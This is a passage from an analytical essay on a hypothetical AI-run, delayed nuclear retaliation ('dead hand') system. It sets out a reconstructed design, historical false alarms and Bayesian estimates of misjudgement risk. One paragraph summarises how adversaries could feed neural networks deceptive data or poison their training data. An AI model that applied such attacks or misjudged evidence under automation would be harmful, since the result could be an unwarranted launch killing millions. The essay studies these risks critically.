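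O'Brien's technical objection is that an AI would have unreliable data in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, while admitting that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. O'Brien replies that a Go player can always see where the stones are, whereas a wartime enemy feeds false information to sensors and then attacks the sensors and the links that carry their data. He would prefer mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or letters of last resort in submarines. Lowther answers that people also make mistakes under stress, that layers of safeguards have caught those mistakes, and that AI would need similar layers. This answer is somewhat convincing for a narrow task such as recognising the heat of a rocket engine, but less so for judging what kind of war has begun, because the layers may then all depend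 on the same bad data.

### A delayed AI-run design, reconstructed

The design below is a reconstruction that no government or author has proposed. It takes the delay and the cancel order from Winnefeld, the detonation requirement from Phillips, the pre-selected responses and automatic mode from Lowther and McGiffin, and the check for lost contact from Perimeter.

| State | What the system does | What moves it on |
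|---|---|---|
| Off | It may help people read warning data, but it cannot order a launch. | The president arms it with an authenticated message. |
| Armed | It monitors the detonation sensors and its links to everyone with launch authority. | Confirmed detonations plus lost contact trigger it. The president can switch it off. |
| Triggered | It stores the evidence, selects the closest pre-approved response and starts the clock. | It begins waiting as soon as the clock starts. |
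| Waiting | It gathers evidence and keeps trying to reach a lawful successor. | A cancel order or contrary evidence stops it. Otherwise the waiting rule decides. |
| Cancelled | It drops the pending response and cannot restart by itself. | A person with authority must arm it again. |
| Order sent | It has transmitted launch orders to the surviving forces. | Nothing. It cannot call back a missile in flight. |

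The delay runs from "triggered" to "order sent". In Winnefeld's scheme a president starts it by giving an order, but in this reconstruction the machine starts it, so a person has approved a general plan but has never seen the evidence for this particular attack. That makes the reconstruction a full dead hand, and it makes the rule that ends the wait much more important.

### Four rules for ending the wait

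A fixed timer is the simplest rule. Everyone can understand it, and a state can tell an enemy about it in advance. But a timer can't take new information into account, so the delay is useful only if someone survives who can assess that information and cancel the strike. If nobody can, waiting ten hours instead of one only postpones the strike.

An AI-run system could wait for confirmed nuclear detonations instead of relying on a cancel order to stop a mistaken launch. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT argue in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that only a detonation can make a country confident that it is under nuclear attack. Satellites and radars can confirm that missiles are coming, but not that the warheads are armed. Waiting also doesn't increase the number of bombs that hit the country, because those missiles are already on their way. However, this rule doesn't identify the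 attacker, and the system's designers must choose how many explosions should trigger retaliation. One explosion might be an accident or the work of terrorists, while requiring twenty might let a small decapitation strike go unanswered.

An AI-run system could wait until the evidence of an attack passes a threshold. Using everything it can observe, the software might estimate the probability of a nuclear attack by a particular country and send the order only if the estimate exceeds, say, 99.9 per cent. Unlike a timer, this rule can respond to evidence that points away from an attack. But the designers would also have to decide what the system does if the estimate stays at 95 per cent while the batteries run down. Firing at that point would mean retaliating on less evidence than the threshold requires, while standing down would let an attacker escape retaliation by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

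The last rule is to wait for a lawful successor. In the United States, the vice president comes next, followed by the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The system would keep the forces ready while it searched for a surviving successor. Without a time limit, this rule leaves the decision with a person, so the system is no longer a dead hand. However, an enemy who killed everyone in the line of succession would face no retaliation. With a time limit, the system would retaliate on its own if it found no successor in time, as it would under a fixed timer.

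The search might also fail for reasons other than an attack. Phillips reports that on 24 November 1961, every link between the US bomber command and the air-defence headquarters went dead at once, cutting off news from the early-warning radars. Bomber crews started their engines. The links were meant to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had cut the lines. Officers radioed a bomber flying near the radar base in Greenland, and its crew contacted the base and learned that there had been no attack.

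The safest way to combine these rules is probably to make retaliation easier to delay or cancel than to launch. Detonations would be necessary to start the waiting period but would not be enough to trigger a launch. New evidence could cancel or prolong the wait but never shorten it, and a successor could take over at any time. If nobody has answered by the end of the wait, firing would preserve the threat of retaliation, while standing down would avoid an unauthorised war, and engineering cannot settle which matters more.

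### What AI adds to a timer and a few sensors

A clock, detonation detectors and a radio could carry out the first two rules. Phillips's procedure uses no AI, and adding it would only create more ways to fail. AI becomes useful when the system has to interpret its situation, for example by combining seismic, satellite and radio data that partly conflict, inferring who attacked, or finding the pre-approved response that best fits a strike nobody planned for. During a long delay, it might also detect that reports of destruction were wrong, or recognise a survivor's attempt to make contact through an unusual channel.

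Lowther and McGiffin's main reason for using AI is speed, which matters little if the system waits before retaliating. A system with six hours to spare does not need to classify a heat signature in a second. In 2019 they listed absorbing an attack before deciding as an alternative to AI. That seems right for a country whose leaders survive, because people can interpret the evidence. AI has a distinct role only when no qualified people are left to interpret it, which also means nobody can correct the AI's mistakes.

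Falcone and colleagues note that missile launches are rare, so developers would have to train warning software largely on simulations, which rely on intelligence about enemy weapons, and that intelligence may be wrong. If the software reports only "attack" or "no attack", an operator has less evidence for judging whether a missile is there than if he read the radar data himself.

### How long could it wait?

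How long an AI-run system could wait depends partly on its weapons. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose cannons* that submarines at sea could wait days, weeks or months. Bombers are less suited to waiting. They have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, so crews would have to load them before they could escape, and their time in the air would depend on fuel and tankers.

Silo-based missiles may survive an attack better than their reputation suggests. Montoya and Kemp simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American missiles, running each 10,000 times and assuming that every Russian weapon worked perfectly. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 missiles, and an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles left about 102. They think 102 would be enough, because if the United States fired all 400 on warning, it would aim about 300 at Russian missile silos and other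 nuclear bases. Most of those targets would be empty after an all-out attack, and the surviving missiles could cover the remaining targets.

In *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, Lowther and Derek Williams, a B-52 weapons officer, reply that if American missiles stayed in their silos, Russia could attack, find the survivors by satellite and destroy them in a second wave. Their argument concerns a force that is off alert, but a known delay of several hours gives Russia the same opportunity. This is a good reason not to count the 205 survivors of a light attack as safe, because Russia would still have weapons in reserve. The objection is weaker for the 102 survivors, because Russia would have used all its deployed ballistic missiles to reduce the force to that number. A delayed system should therefore rely mainly on submarines at sea and treat any surviving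 silos as extra.

Communications are likely to fail long before the submarines do. Blair, who served as a missile launch officer and later supported the airborne command post, expects the American command network to collapse within minutes, or hours at most. In the 1970s the command post aircraft orbited around the clock as the best hope of passing on a launch order. Its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam when it unwound, and according to studies, electromagnetic pulse would leave the pilot unable to steer. Engineers have since protected the electronics of command aircraft, but the aircraft still have to land. An AI system would also need electricity and cooling for its computers, and none of these proposals includes an estimate of how long backup power would last.

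If the network might fail at any moment, designers will be tempted to have the system fire while it still can, so that a failing connection becomes a reason to launch. The delay would then shrink when the system had the least information.

Blair's remedy is a network that lasts as long as the submarines, with many cheap satellites, replacements for lost ones, and command posts on land and at sea. He estimated that annual spending would have to rise from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. Leaders could then take days or weeks to decide, and he thinks they would not need to delegate the decision. There would also be no need to delegate it to a machine, unless the attack had killed every successor, because a network able to carry an AI's order after six hours could also carry a human's.

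Sensors are the remaining limit. Lowther and Williams expect a Russian attack to begin by blinding warning satellites and hitting radars and command sites, and Montoya and Kemp note that even simple ground-based lasers could disable the satellites. So in a real attack, the best evidence might come in the first hour, with little after it. Designers could reduce the problem by storing early readings in several places. In a false alarm, the sensors keep working, and each hour without signs of an attack makes it less likely that one happened.

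### A real attack and a false alarm

The timelines below use Blair's figures for the American warning process and the reconstructed design with an illustrative six-hour delay. The false alarm has the same cause as the one on 9 November 1979, when a training tape made US warning computers show first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Staff found the error in time in 1979, but in this scenario they do not.

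| Time | Real attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Satellites detect rocket plumes over Russia. | The tape displays a mass launch. |
| 4 minutes | Warning crews report high confidence. | Warning crews report high confidence. |
| 10 minutes | Officers brief the president. | Officers brief the president. |
| 15 minutes | Radars confirm the missiles. The president arms the system. | The tape imitates radar confirmation. The president arms the system. |
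| 30 minutes | Warheads explode and contact with the leadership fails. The six-hour clock starts. | Nothing explodes and contact holds. The system stays armed. |
| 45 minutes | The system tries to reach successors. | The president switches it off. |
| 2 hours | Most warning sensors have failed. The system keeps its stored evidence. | Investigators find the tape. |
| 6½ hours | Nobody has answered. The system sends the launch order. | |
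| About 7 hours | Submarine-launched warheads reach Russia. | |

No cancel order is needed when the false alarm ends, because the system never left the armed state. Under a decide-under-attack policy, the president would have had a strike pending at minute 15 and would have needed to cancel it. In the first half hour, only the detonation requirement prevents a mistaken strike, and the six-hour delay adds no protection.

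The six-hour delay matters if an accidental nuclear explosion near the capital cuts the links to the leadership, a rarer case to which Perimeter is also vulnerable. A system without a delay would fire. During the six hours, the vice president might reach a working transmitter, or the software might detect no second explosion.

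## How could the system misjudge whether an attack has happened?

The reconstructed AI-run design starts its clock when nuclear weapons have exploded and the leadership has gone silent. Before it retaliates, it has to be right about four things: whether the explosions were nuclear, whether they were an attack, which country attacked, and whether the leaders are dead or cut off. A mistake about any of these could kill millions of people in a country that had not attacked, or leave a real attack unanswered.

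The historical record is mostly about whether missiles are on their way, a judgement made before any detonation. Several early-warning systems have falsely reported a nuclear attack, and none has ever observed a real one. These false alarms matter even for a system that waits for detonations, because they might lead a president to arm it and because they are the best evidence of how sensors, computers and crews go wrong.

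### The moon, a test program and a cheap chip

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser recounts. Officers at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, soon realised the mistake, though exactly how long they took is unclear.

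A system that fired once it put the probability of an attack at 99.9 per cent might have fired almost at once in response to radar echoes from the moon, whereas one that waited for detonations would not have. That figure presumably measured how closely the echoes matched what was expected from missiles by the programmers, who had not allowed for the moon.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack set off an alarm at NORAD. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation software was testing NORAD's computers and somehow ended up on the live warning display. The same source calls the popular explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

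The display was convincing because the software was imitating a real attack. According to the Star-Advertiser, the United States reacted to it for about six minutes, during which ten interceptors took off and missile bases went on a low level of alert. The alert ended because neither the early-warning radars nor the satellites showed any missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. There was also some scepticism from the beginning because relations with Moscow happened to be fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

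Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning saying that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because William Odom, the aide who phoned Brzezinski, described monitoring the June warning conference in a note that the Archive also published.

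If the United States had owned a delayed system, Carter might have armed it on that evidence. The system would not have retaliated if it received its detonation reports directly from the detectors. It would have been much less safe if the reports passed through NORAD's computers, because a simulated Soviet attack could easily include exploding warheads, and the same software would then have produced both the warning and the apparent proof. This would be a common-cause error, in which one fault misleads several sensors or safeguards at once.

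Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct a false alarm that lasted 33 minutes on 3 June 1980. At 2:25 in the morning, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the display cleared. Then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon began showing a different attack. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific. NORAD did not formally rule out an attack until 2:54.

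Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarm for the Senate and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traced it to the equipment that packaged NORAD's messages. To check that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The crews had reason to disbelieve the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

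The chip, which cost less than 50 cents, may not be the whole explanation. Podvig points out that random twos don't account for the 9,000 missiles on one display on 28 May or the six on another on 6 June. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. In testimony in 1985, Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip, and put the cost of the repairs at more than $16 million. According to a summary of that testimony, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, false events were still occurring.

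A delayed system would probably have caught this error too, but Brown's memo to Carter records that the display at one point showed 220 missiles that "had already impacted." In October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile and generated what Hart and Goldwater call "a false launch and impact report", though this may have been only a predicted impact. A system that relies on a computer's report that missiles have landed does not have proof of an attack, however long it waits.

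### What Petrov and Yeltsin actually did

The political scientist Nathan Orlando repeats the popular story of Stanislav Petrov in a journal article summarised by the Russian outlet RTVI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles. In this story, procedure required Petrov to tell his superiors, who would almost certainly have ordered a launch, and he prevented a nuclear war by doing nothing.

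*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) corrects most of this account. Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the computer apparently sent it up to the General Staff automatically. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the visual picture from the satellites showed no launch, and he reported that the alarm was false. An official commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

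Podvig finds no evidence that higher command posts were preparing to treat the alarm as real. He thinks Soviet leaders would at worst have issued the preliminary command, which is not a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

He says almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and procedures. He is more persuasive about what the procedure required than about what frightened leaders would have done. But if he is right, the Soviet Union in 1983 already had a delayed retaliation system run by people, and its rule of waiting for detonations would have prevented a launch over this false alarm even if Petrov had believed the computer.

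Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning matter to anyone who would replace him with software. He thought a sudden attack was unlikely, a real one would have involved far more than five missiles, and the satellite system was new and unreliable. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that his console gave the warning the highest reliability rating. This made him more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in those conditions.

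A programmer could write Petrov's second reason into software as a rule that a handful of missiles isn't an attack. That rule gave the right answer in 1983, but a decapitation strike might need only a handful of missiles. A system following the rule might therefore miss the very attack a dead hand is supposed to retaliate against.

The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 is different because the sensors worked. Scientists launched the rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres in view of a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but according to Podvig, the radar's operators most likely never received the notice.

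Podvig reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed the popular story that Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase while the rocket was in the air. Yeltsin said the day after the launch that he had used it, but some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him that day. It is unclear how long the alarm lasted or what settled it. No account describes the leadership issuing even the preliminary command.

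A delayed system would not have fired in response to Norway's 1995 rocket launch, because nothing exploded. But the evidence Russia's radar operators lacked was Norway's letter announcing the launch, and neither more time nor a better radar would have provided it.

### Errors that remain after waiting

None of these alarms came with an explosion, so they provide little evidence about what happens after one. How much waiting reduces the total risk has to be calculated, but waiting clearly would not prevent every error.

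A system that checks separately for ground shaking, pressure waves and radiation could mistake a conventional attack on a capital for a nuclear one. Conventional explosions cause the first two, and the attack might also release radiation if it hits a reactor or a nuclear weapons store. Designers can require the three signs to match in time and strength, but a stricter test is more likely to miss a real nuclear attack, especially one that has already damaged the detectors.

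A state also has to decide whether a conventional strike that kills its leaders should count as a trigger. Podvig notes that Russia's current doctrine allows nuclear use when there is reliable data about a massive missile or air attack, and does not require the attack to be nuclear. An AI following that doctrine might retaliate for a conventional strike even if it had judged the attack correctly.

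The system would have to tell an attack from an accident, and weapons accidents have come close to testing this. In September 1977, sailors in Kamchatka damaged the fuel tanks of a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed in the water intact. NDTV's *8 Times When World Came Close To Nuclear War* reports that when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. A terrorist bomb would be even harder to interpret, because it is an attack but there may be no country to retaliate against.

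A Soviet insider told Podvig in an interview that Soviet leaders might have treated a single detonation as an accident and not retaliated. An AI could follow the same rule and use the delay to see whether more explosions followed, but it might then leave a small decapitation strike unanswered.

**Who did it?** On 1 September 1983, Soviet controllers mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane they had been tracking. The airliner had strayed off course and crossed the plane's path. As Chatham House recounts, the controllers lost the first aircraft and picked up the second, which also had four engines under its wings. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but the controllers did not change their minds. He received the order to fire, and all 269 people on board the airliner died.

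A dead hand could make a similar mistake with a nuclear explosion. If satellites track a missile from a silo in Siberia, there is little doubt about who fired it. A missile from a submarine is harder to attribute because several countries have missile submarines, and a bomb in a ship or lorry leaves no track. Investigators can look for clues in the debris, but a machine could hardly get samples collected and analysed in six hours with nobody answering.

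The system would then have to rely on what its designers told it before the war. If the president armed it during a crisis with Russia, Russia would be the obvious suspect, and any third country that wanted to start a war between the two would know this. Pre-approved responses make the problem worse if they cover only the expected enemies, because software that must pick the closest match will pick one even when the true attacker isn't on the list.

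False alarms can also wrongly implicate a specific country. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to demonstrate his equipment to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

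**Are the leaders gone?** The system could lose contact with leaders who are still alive. A power failure, a cyberattack or an evacuation could cut communications, as the relay-station fire did in 1961. A surviving leader might also have no working transmitter, or might have lost the codes that prove her identity.

The system could also wrongly conclude that a leader had survived. In the 1979 alarm, the president's emergency command plane took off without the president or the defence secretary on board. Such a departure could mislead a system that treated it as a sign that a leader was alive, and so could a working link to a bunker where everyone was dead.

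Waiting probably helps most with this last judgement, because engineers can repair lines and survivors can find a radio. It helps least with identifying the attacker. If the people who would investigate the attack are dead, the system may have no more evidence in the sixth hour than in the first.

### A model that expected war

More data did not correct the best-known computer model of nuclear danger, because its builders had already assumed what the data meant. In the early 1980s, the KGB ran a program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to a Business Insider article that draws on a declassified American report, VRYAN combined more than 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic information into a measure of Soviet strength relative to the United States. More than 200 KGB employees worked solely on entering new data.

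A score of 60 or more meant the Soviet Union was strong enough to deter an American first strike, and 70 was a comfortable margin. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to the report, which is partly redacted here, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. The score was 45 in 1984.

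VRYAN's builders assumed that the United States would attack if the Soviet Union became weak enough, so the program treated Soviet decline as a sign of danger without assessing whether the United States wanted a war. The Soviet economy really was declining, but VRYAN could have measured that decline perfectly and still been wrong about the chance of an American attack.

How much this mattered is uncertain. The American report found no link between VRYAN and any operational plan, and no sign that the Soviet leadership acted on VRYAN's conclusions. But the same expectation shaped Operation RYaN, in which Soviet intelligence officers abroad searched for signs of a coming first strike. Chatham House describes a cycle in which inflated reports created demand for more. Soviet analysts looking for preparations for war saw signs of them in NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which rehearsed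 the release of nuclear weapons.

An AI dead hand might inherit this kind of error through its initial estimate of war risk. A system that begins with a high estimate needs less evidence to reach its threshold, and it may mistake a power cut for sabotage or an accident for the opening strike. Delay won't necessarily correct this, because the system will interpret evidence from the next six hours with the same assumptions.

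### Learning without examples

Machine learning works best when developers have many examples of each thing the program must recognise. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about warning data and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, but none of these involved an actual attack. A program that always reported "no attack" would have scored perfectly on this record, even though it could never detect one.

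Even ordinary warning software would have to learn largely from simulations, as Falcone and colleagues noted. A system that waits would depend on them even more, because it would have to interpret sensor and network data from the hours after a nuclear attack, and nobody has recorded such data for a modern country. The simulations would therefore reflect what their designers think a war would look like, much as VRYAN did.

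The system could also misclassify unfamiliar weapons. In March 1980, the Soviet Navy fired four missiles in a training exercise. The type was well known, but the predicted path of one missile was odd enough to bring senior officers into an American warning conference. A new kind of missile in a real war might look like nothing in the training data, and the software would still have to classify it.

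In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warned that systems built from hand-written rules often perform poorly in novel situations. An adversary could craft false data that neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, would misidentify with high confidence. It might also tamper with a network's training data so that the network learned to make mistakes. The three concluded that such tools were not mature enough to operate without human control in nuclear operations.

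That judgement was about the AI of 2019. Orlando's more recent complaint that AI cannot cope with novelty also relies on old evidence, such as CAPTCHA tests and ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its reasoning. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and some of these weaknesses may have shrunk. But even with better models, developers would still have no records of real nuclear wars to check the system's judgements against.

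Overconfidence in a dead hand would be especially hard to detect because there is no comparable record of nuclear attacks to check its estimates against. A weather program can be tested by counting how often it rained on a thousand days when it forecast a 90 per cent chance of rain. A dead hand's estimate of 99.9 per cent certainty would be an extrapolation from simulations, and the Greenland radar and Petrov's satellites both produced false alarms with high confidence ratings.

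An enemy could also disguise a real attack as a malfunction, or a third party could make an accident look like an attack. Hart and Goldwater worried about the first kind of deception, and asked whether crews would still recognise a real attack if stray data came just before it. A long delay should make deception harder, because someone has to keep several independent sensors consistently wrong for hours instead of minutes. But an attacker who has destroyed most of the sensors has fewer to deceive.

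### When people trust the display

A human who can cancel the strike is a weaker safeguard if false data has already convinced him that an attack is happening. In June 1980, the crews at Strategic Air Command had two displays, one fed directly by the satellites and some of the radars, and one showing NORAD's processed analysis. The first showed no attack, but the crews still gave a lot of weight to the false numbers on the second.

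The second alarm, on 6 June, is harder to excuse. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as three days earlier, hoping to reproduce the fault. When false missiles reappeared, Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to their aircraft, and it kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the warning conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater took a more favorable view. They pointed out that command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, and that people had prevented any irrevocable step. Starting a bomber's engines is indeed reversible. But on 3 June the crews decided early that the warning was wrong and still followed the procedure for a warning that might be right. Podvig suggests it might have helped if their checklist had let them say that they did not trust the machine and did not know why it was behaving this way.

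The fault was recognizable in 1980 because the numbers on the screen were erratic. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead. A mistaken assessment might be coherent and well argued, and calling NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how the AI had reached it.

Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet systems among the factors that reduced nuclear danger, because operators expected malfunctions. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. An AI that had performed perfectly in every exercise for ten years would give its operators much less reason for suspicion, so they would be more likely to miss a rare error.

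For a dead hand, automation bias matters most when the system reaches a lawful successor. Suppose the agriculture secretary answers from a damaged bunker in the fourth hour. She can cancel the strike, but her only information may be the machine's report that Russia has destroyed Washington and that retaliation begins in two hours. The system could show her the original sensor readings, list the sensors that have stopped reporting and give the best case against its conclusion. That would help somewhat, though she would still have little time and perhaps nobody to ask.

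### Could AI catch what people miss?

Supporters of AI in early warning reasonably reply that most of the famous false alarms came from failures to compare information that someone already had, and that software is good at making comparisons. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than human analysts, compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and detect when a sensor's readings suggest a fault.

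The old cases partly support her. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data should have rejected the June 1980 warning in seconds. One with access to Norway's notice could have identified the 1995 rocket. But simple fixes can provide much of the same protection. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and stopped sending line checks in the format of an attack warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

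The recent developments Agahi reports are mostly plans and aims. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to develop technology that combines data from many sources and finds connections analysts might miss. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. These projects show that the US military takes the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that the technology produces fewer errors in a crisis.

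Agahi also cites the US military's use of AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the 2026 war against Iran. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. She presents it as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Choosing targets in a conventional war and assessing a nuclear attack are different tasks, so the strike is weak evidence about error rates in early warning, but both tasks depend on good input.

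Detecting more is not always safer. During Able Archer, American warning systems missed an unusual Soviet alert, partly because communications intelligence did not reach the people who needed it. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of US forces, and the crisis passed. He later wrote that if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert, he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given. An AI that combined every source might have shown him that scale, and he might then have recommended an alert that frightened Soviet leaders further.

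The strongest case for AI is in ordinary early warning, where it could help people reject false missile tracks while the sensors work and someone can check its answers. A dead hand that requires detonations before it launches is already well protected against false tracks. It has more trouble deciding who caused an explosion and whether leaders who have gone silent are dead, and a program that recognises missiles by their speed and shape would not help much with either.

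## How much does waiting reduce the chance of a mistaken launch?

Waiting makes a mistaken launch less likely only if the delay brings evidence that the original fault could not also have produced. The size of the reduction can be calculated, but several of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has published reliable figures for a real warning system, so the worked examples below use illustrative numbers.

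### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds of an attack before the evidence arrives, known as the prior odds, by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is an attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one serious false alarm every five years. The chance of a false alarm on any given day is about 1 in 1,800, so an alarm is about 1,800 times more likely on a day with an attack than on a day without one. But if the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. Over a million ordinary days, the system would give an average of about 550 false alarms and one real one.

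Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of an attack that day is 1 per cent. The same alarm is now about 95 per cent likely to be real. The detector is no better than before, and the figure is higher only because an attack was thought more likely before the alarm went off. An officer therefore can't judge how good the detector is from that figure alone.

NORAD formally took prior belief into account in its attack warnings, according to Bruce Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). In Blair's model, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a tense week, intelligence would supply one positive sign, so a single faulty sensor could supply the second. NORAD also worried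 that saboteurs might disable its sensors, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A pessimistic intelligence estimate and a broken radar might therefore have produced a high-confidence warning even though nobody had detected a missile.

The assessment can reasonably take tension into account, since an alarm is more credible when an attack is more likely. But a crisis can also make false alarms more common, because forces disperse, exercises look threatening and hackers are active. If false alarms in a crisis came every three months instead of every five years, the 95 per cent chance that an alarm is real would fall to just under half.

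The prior is also very hard to estimate. In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe use records of wars between states since 1816 to put NATO's chance of being attacked at about 8.8 per cent a year. This averages about 240 in a million per day, and with that prior the ordinary-day alarm would be about 30 per cent likely to be real, instead of 0.2 per cent. Their figure is surely much too high for a nuclear attack, because it covers wars of every kind. But no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so there are no records for calculating a better figure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls probabilities based on so little evidence "fuzzy".

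A president would probably arm a dead hand in a crisis, when its prior would already be high.

### What a confirming signal adds

Suppose a confirming signal, such as a report of nuclear explosions, arrives while the system waits. If this signal is 1,000 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm, the probability that an alarm on an ordinary day reflects a real attack rises from 0.2 per cent to about 64 per cent.

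That calculation treats the two signals as independent, assuming that whatever caused the false alarm does not affect the confirming sensor. Suppose instead that one false alarm in ten also produces a false confirmation, perhaps because both signals pass through the same computer. Confirmation is then only about ten times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm, and the ordinary-day figure reaches only about 2 per cent. Testing the confirming sensor on its own would not reveal this problem.

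The table gives the probability that an attack is real, assuming that the confirming sensor, like the alarm, would detect 99 per cent of attacks.

| Evidence so far | Ordinary day | Day in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Alarm | 0.2% | 95% |
| Alarm and an independent confirming signal | 64% | over 99.99% |
| Alarm and a confirming signal that one false alarm in ten also corrupts | 2% | 99.4% |
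| Alarm, but no confirming signal | 0.002% | 15% |

In a crisis, the shared fault makes a mistaken launch a hundred times more likely. The chance that a confirmed alarm is false is about 1 in 18,000 with independent signals and about 1 in 180 with the shared fault. The software would report near-certainty in both cases, because the chance that the alarm is real is above 99 per cent.

The last row is the best argument for waiting. If the expected explosions never come, the crisis figure falls from 95 per cent to 15 per cent. With the shared fault it still falls to 17 per cent, because nine in ten false alarms do not affect the confirming sensor. Waiting therefore protects well against ordinary false alarms, but poorly against the unusual ones that also produce a false confirmation.

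Silence from the detonation detectors is strong evidence against an attack only if they would almost certainly have reported a real one. If an attacker could silence them half the time, the absence of a signal would lower the probability of a real attack in the crisis case only from 95 to 90 per cent. The detectors therefore have to be numerous and hard to destroy.

Designers would not know in advance how often a fault spreads from one sensor to another, and even modest doubt about whether the signals are independent makes a confirmed alarm much less likely to be real. Suppose they put the chance that the signals are independent at 90 per cent, and the chance that the signals share the one-in-ten fault at 10 per cent. On an ordinary day, a confirmed alarm is then about 14 per cent likely to be real, compared with the 64 per cent they would calculate if they assumed independence.

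Counting how many people or screens agree does not solve this, because they can all be relying on the same false data. According to Podvig, the false attack from the 1978 Soviet radar demonstration appeared at every higher command centre. An AI that counted each centre as separate confirmation would have assigned a very high probability to an attack because of one commander's training data. In March 1979, Soviet equipment processed an American missile trajectory meant for calibration as if it were real.

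### When to stop waiting

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test during the Second World War to decide when enough evidence has come in. A system using it multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the signals as they arrive. It concludes that there has been an attack if the product rises above an upper limit, and that there has not if the product falls below a lower limit. Otherwise, it keeps waiting.

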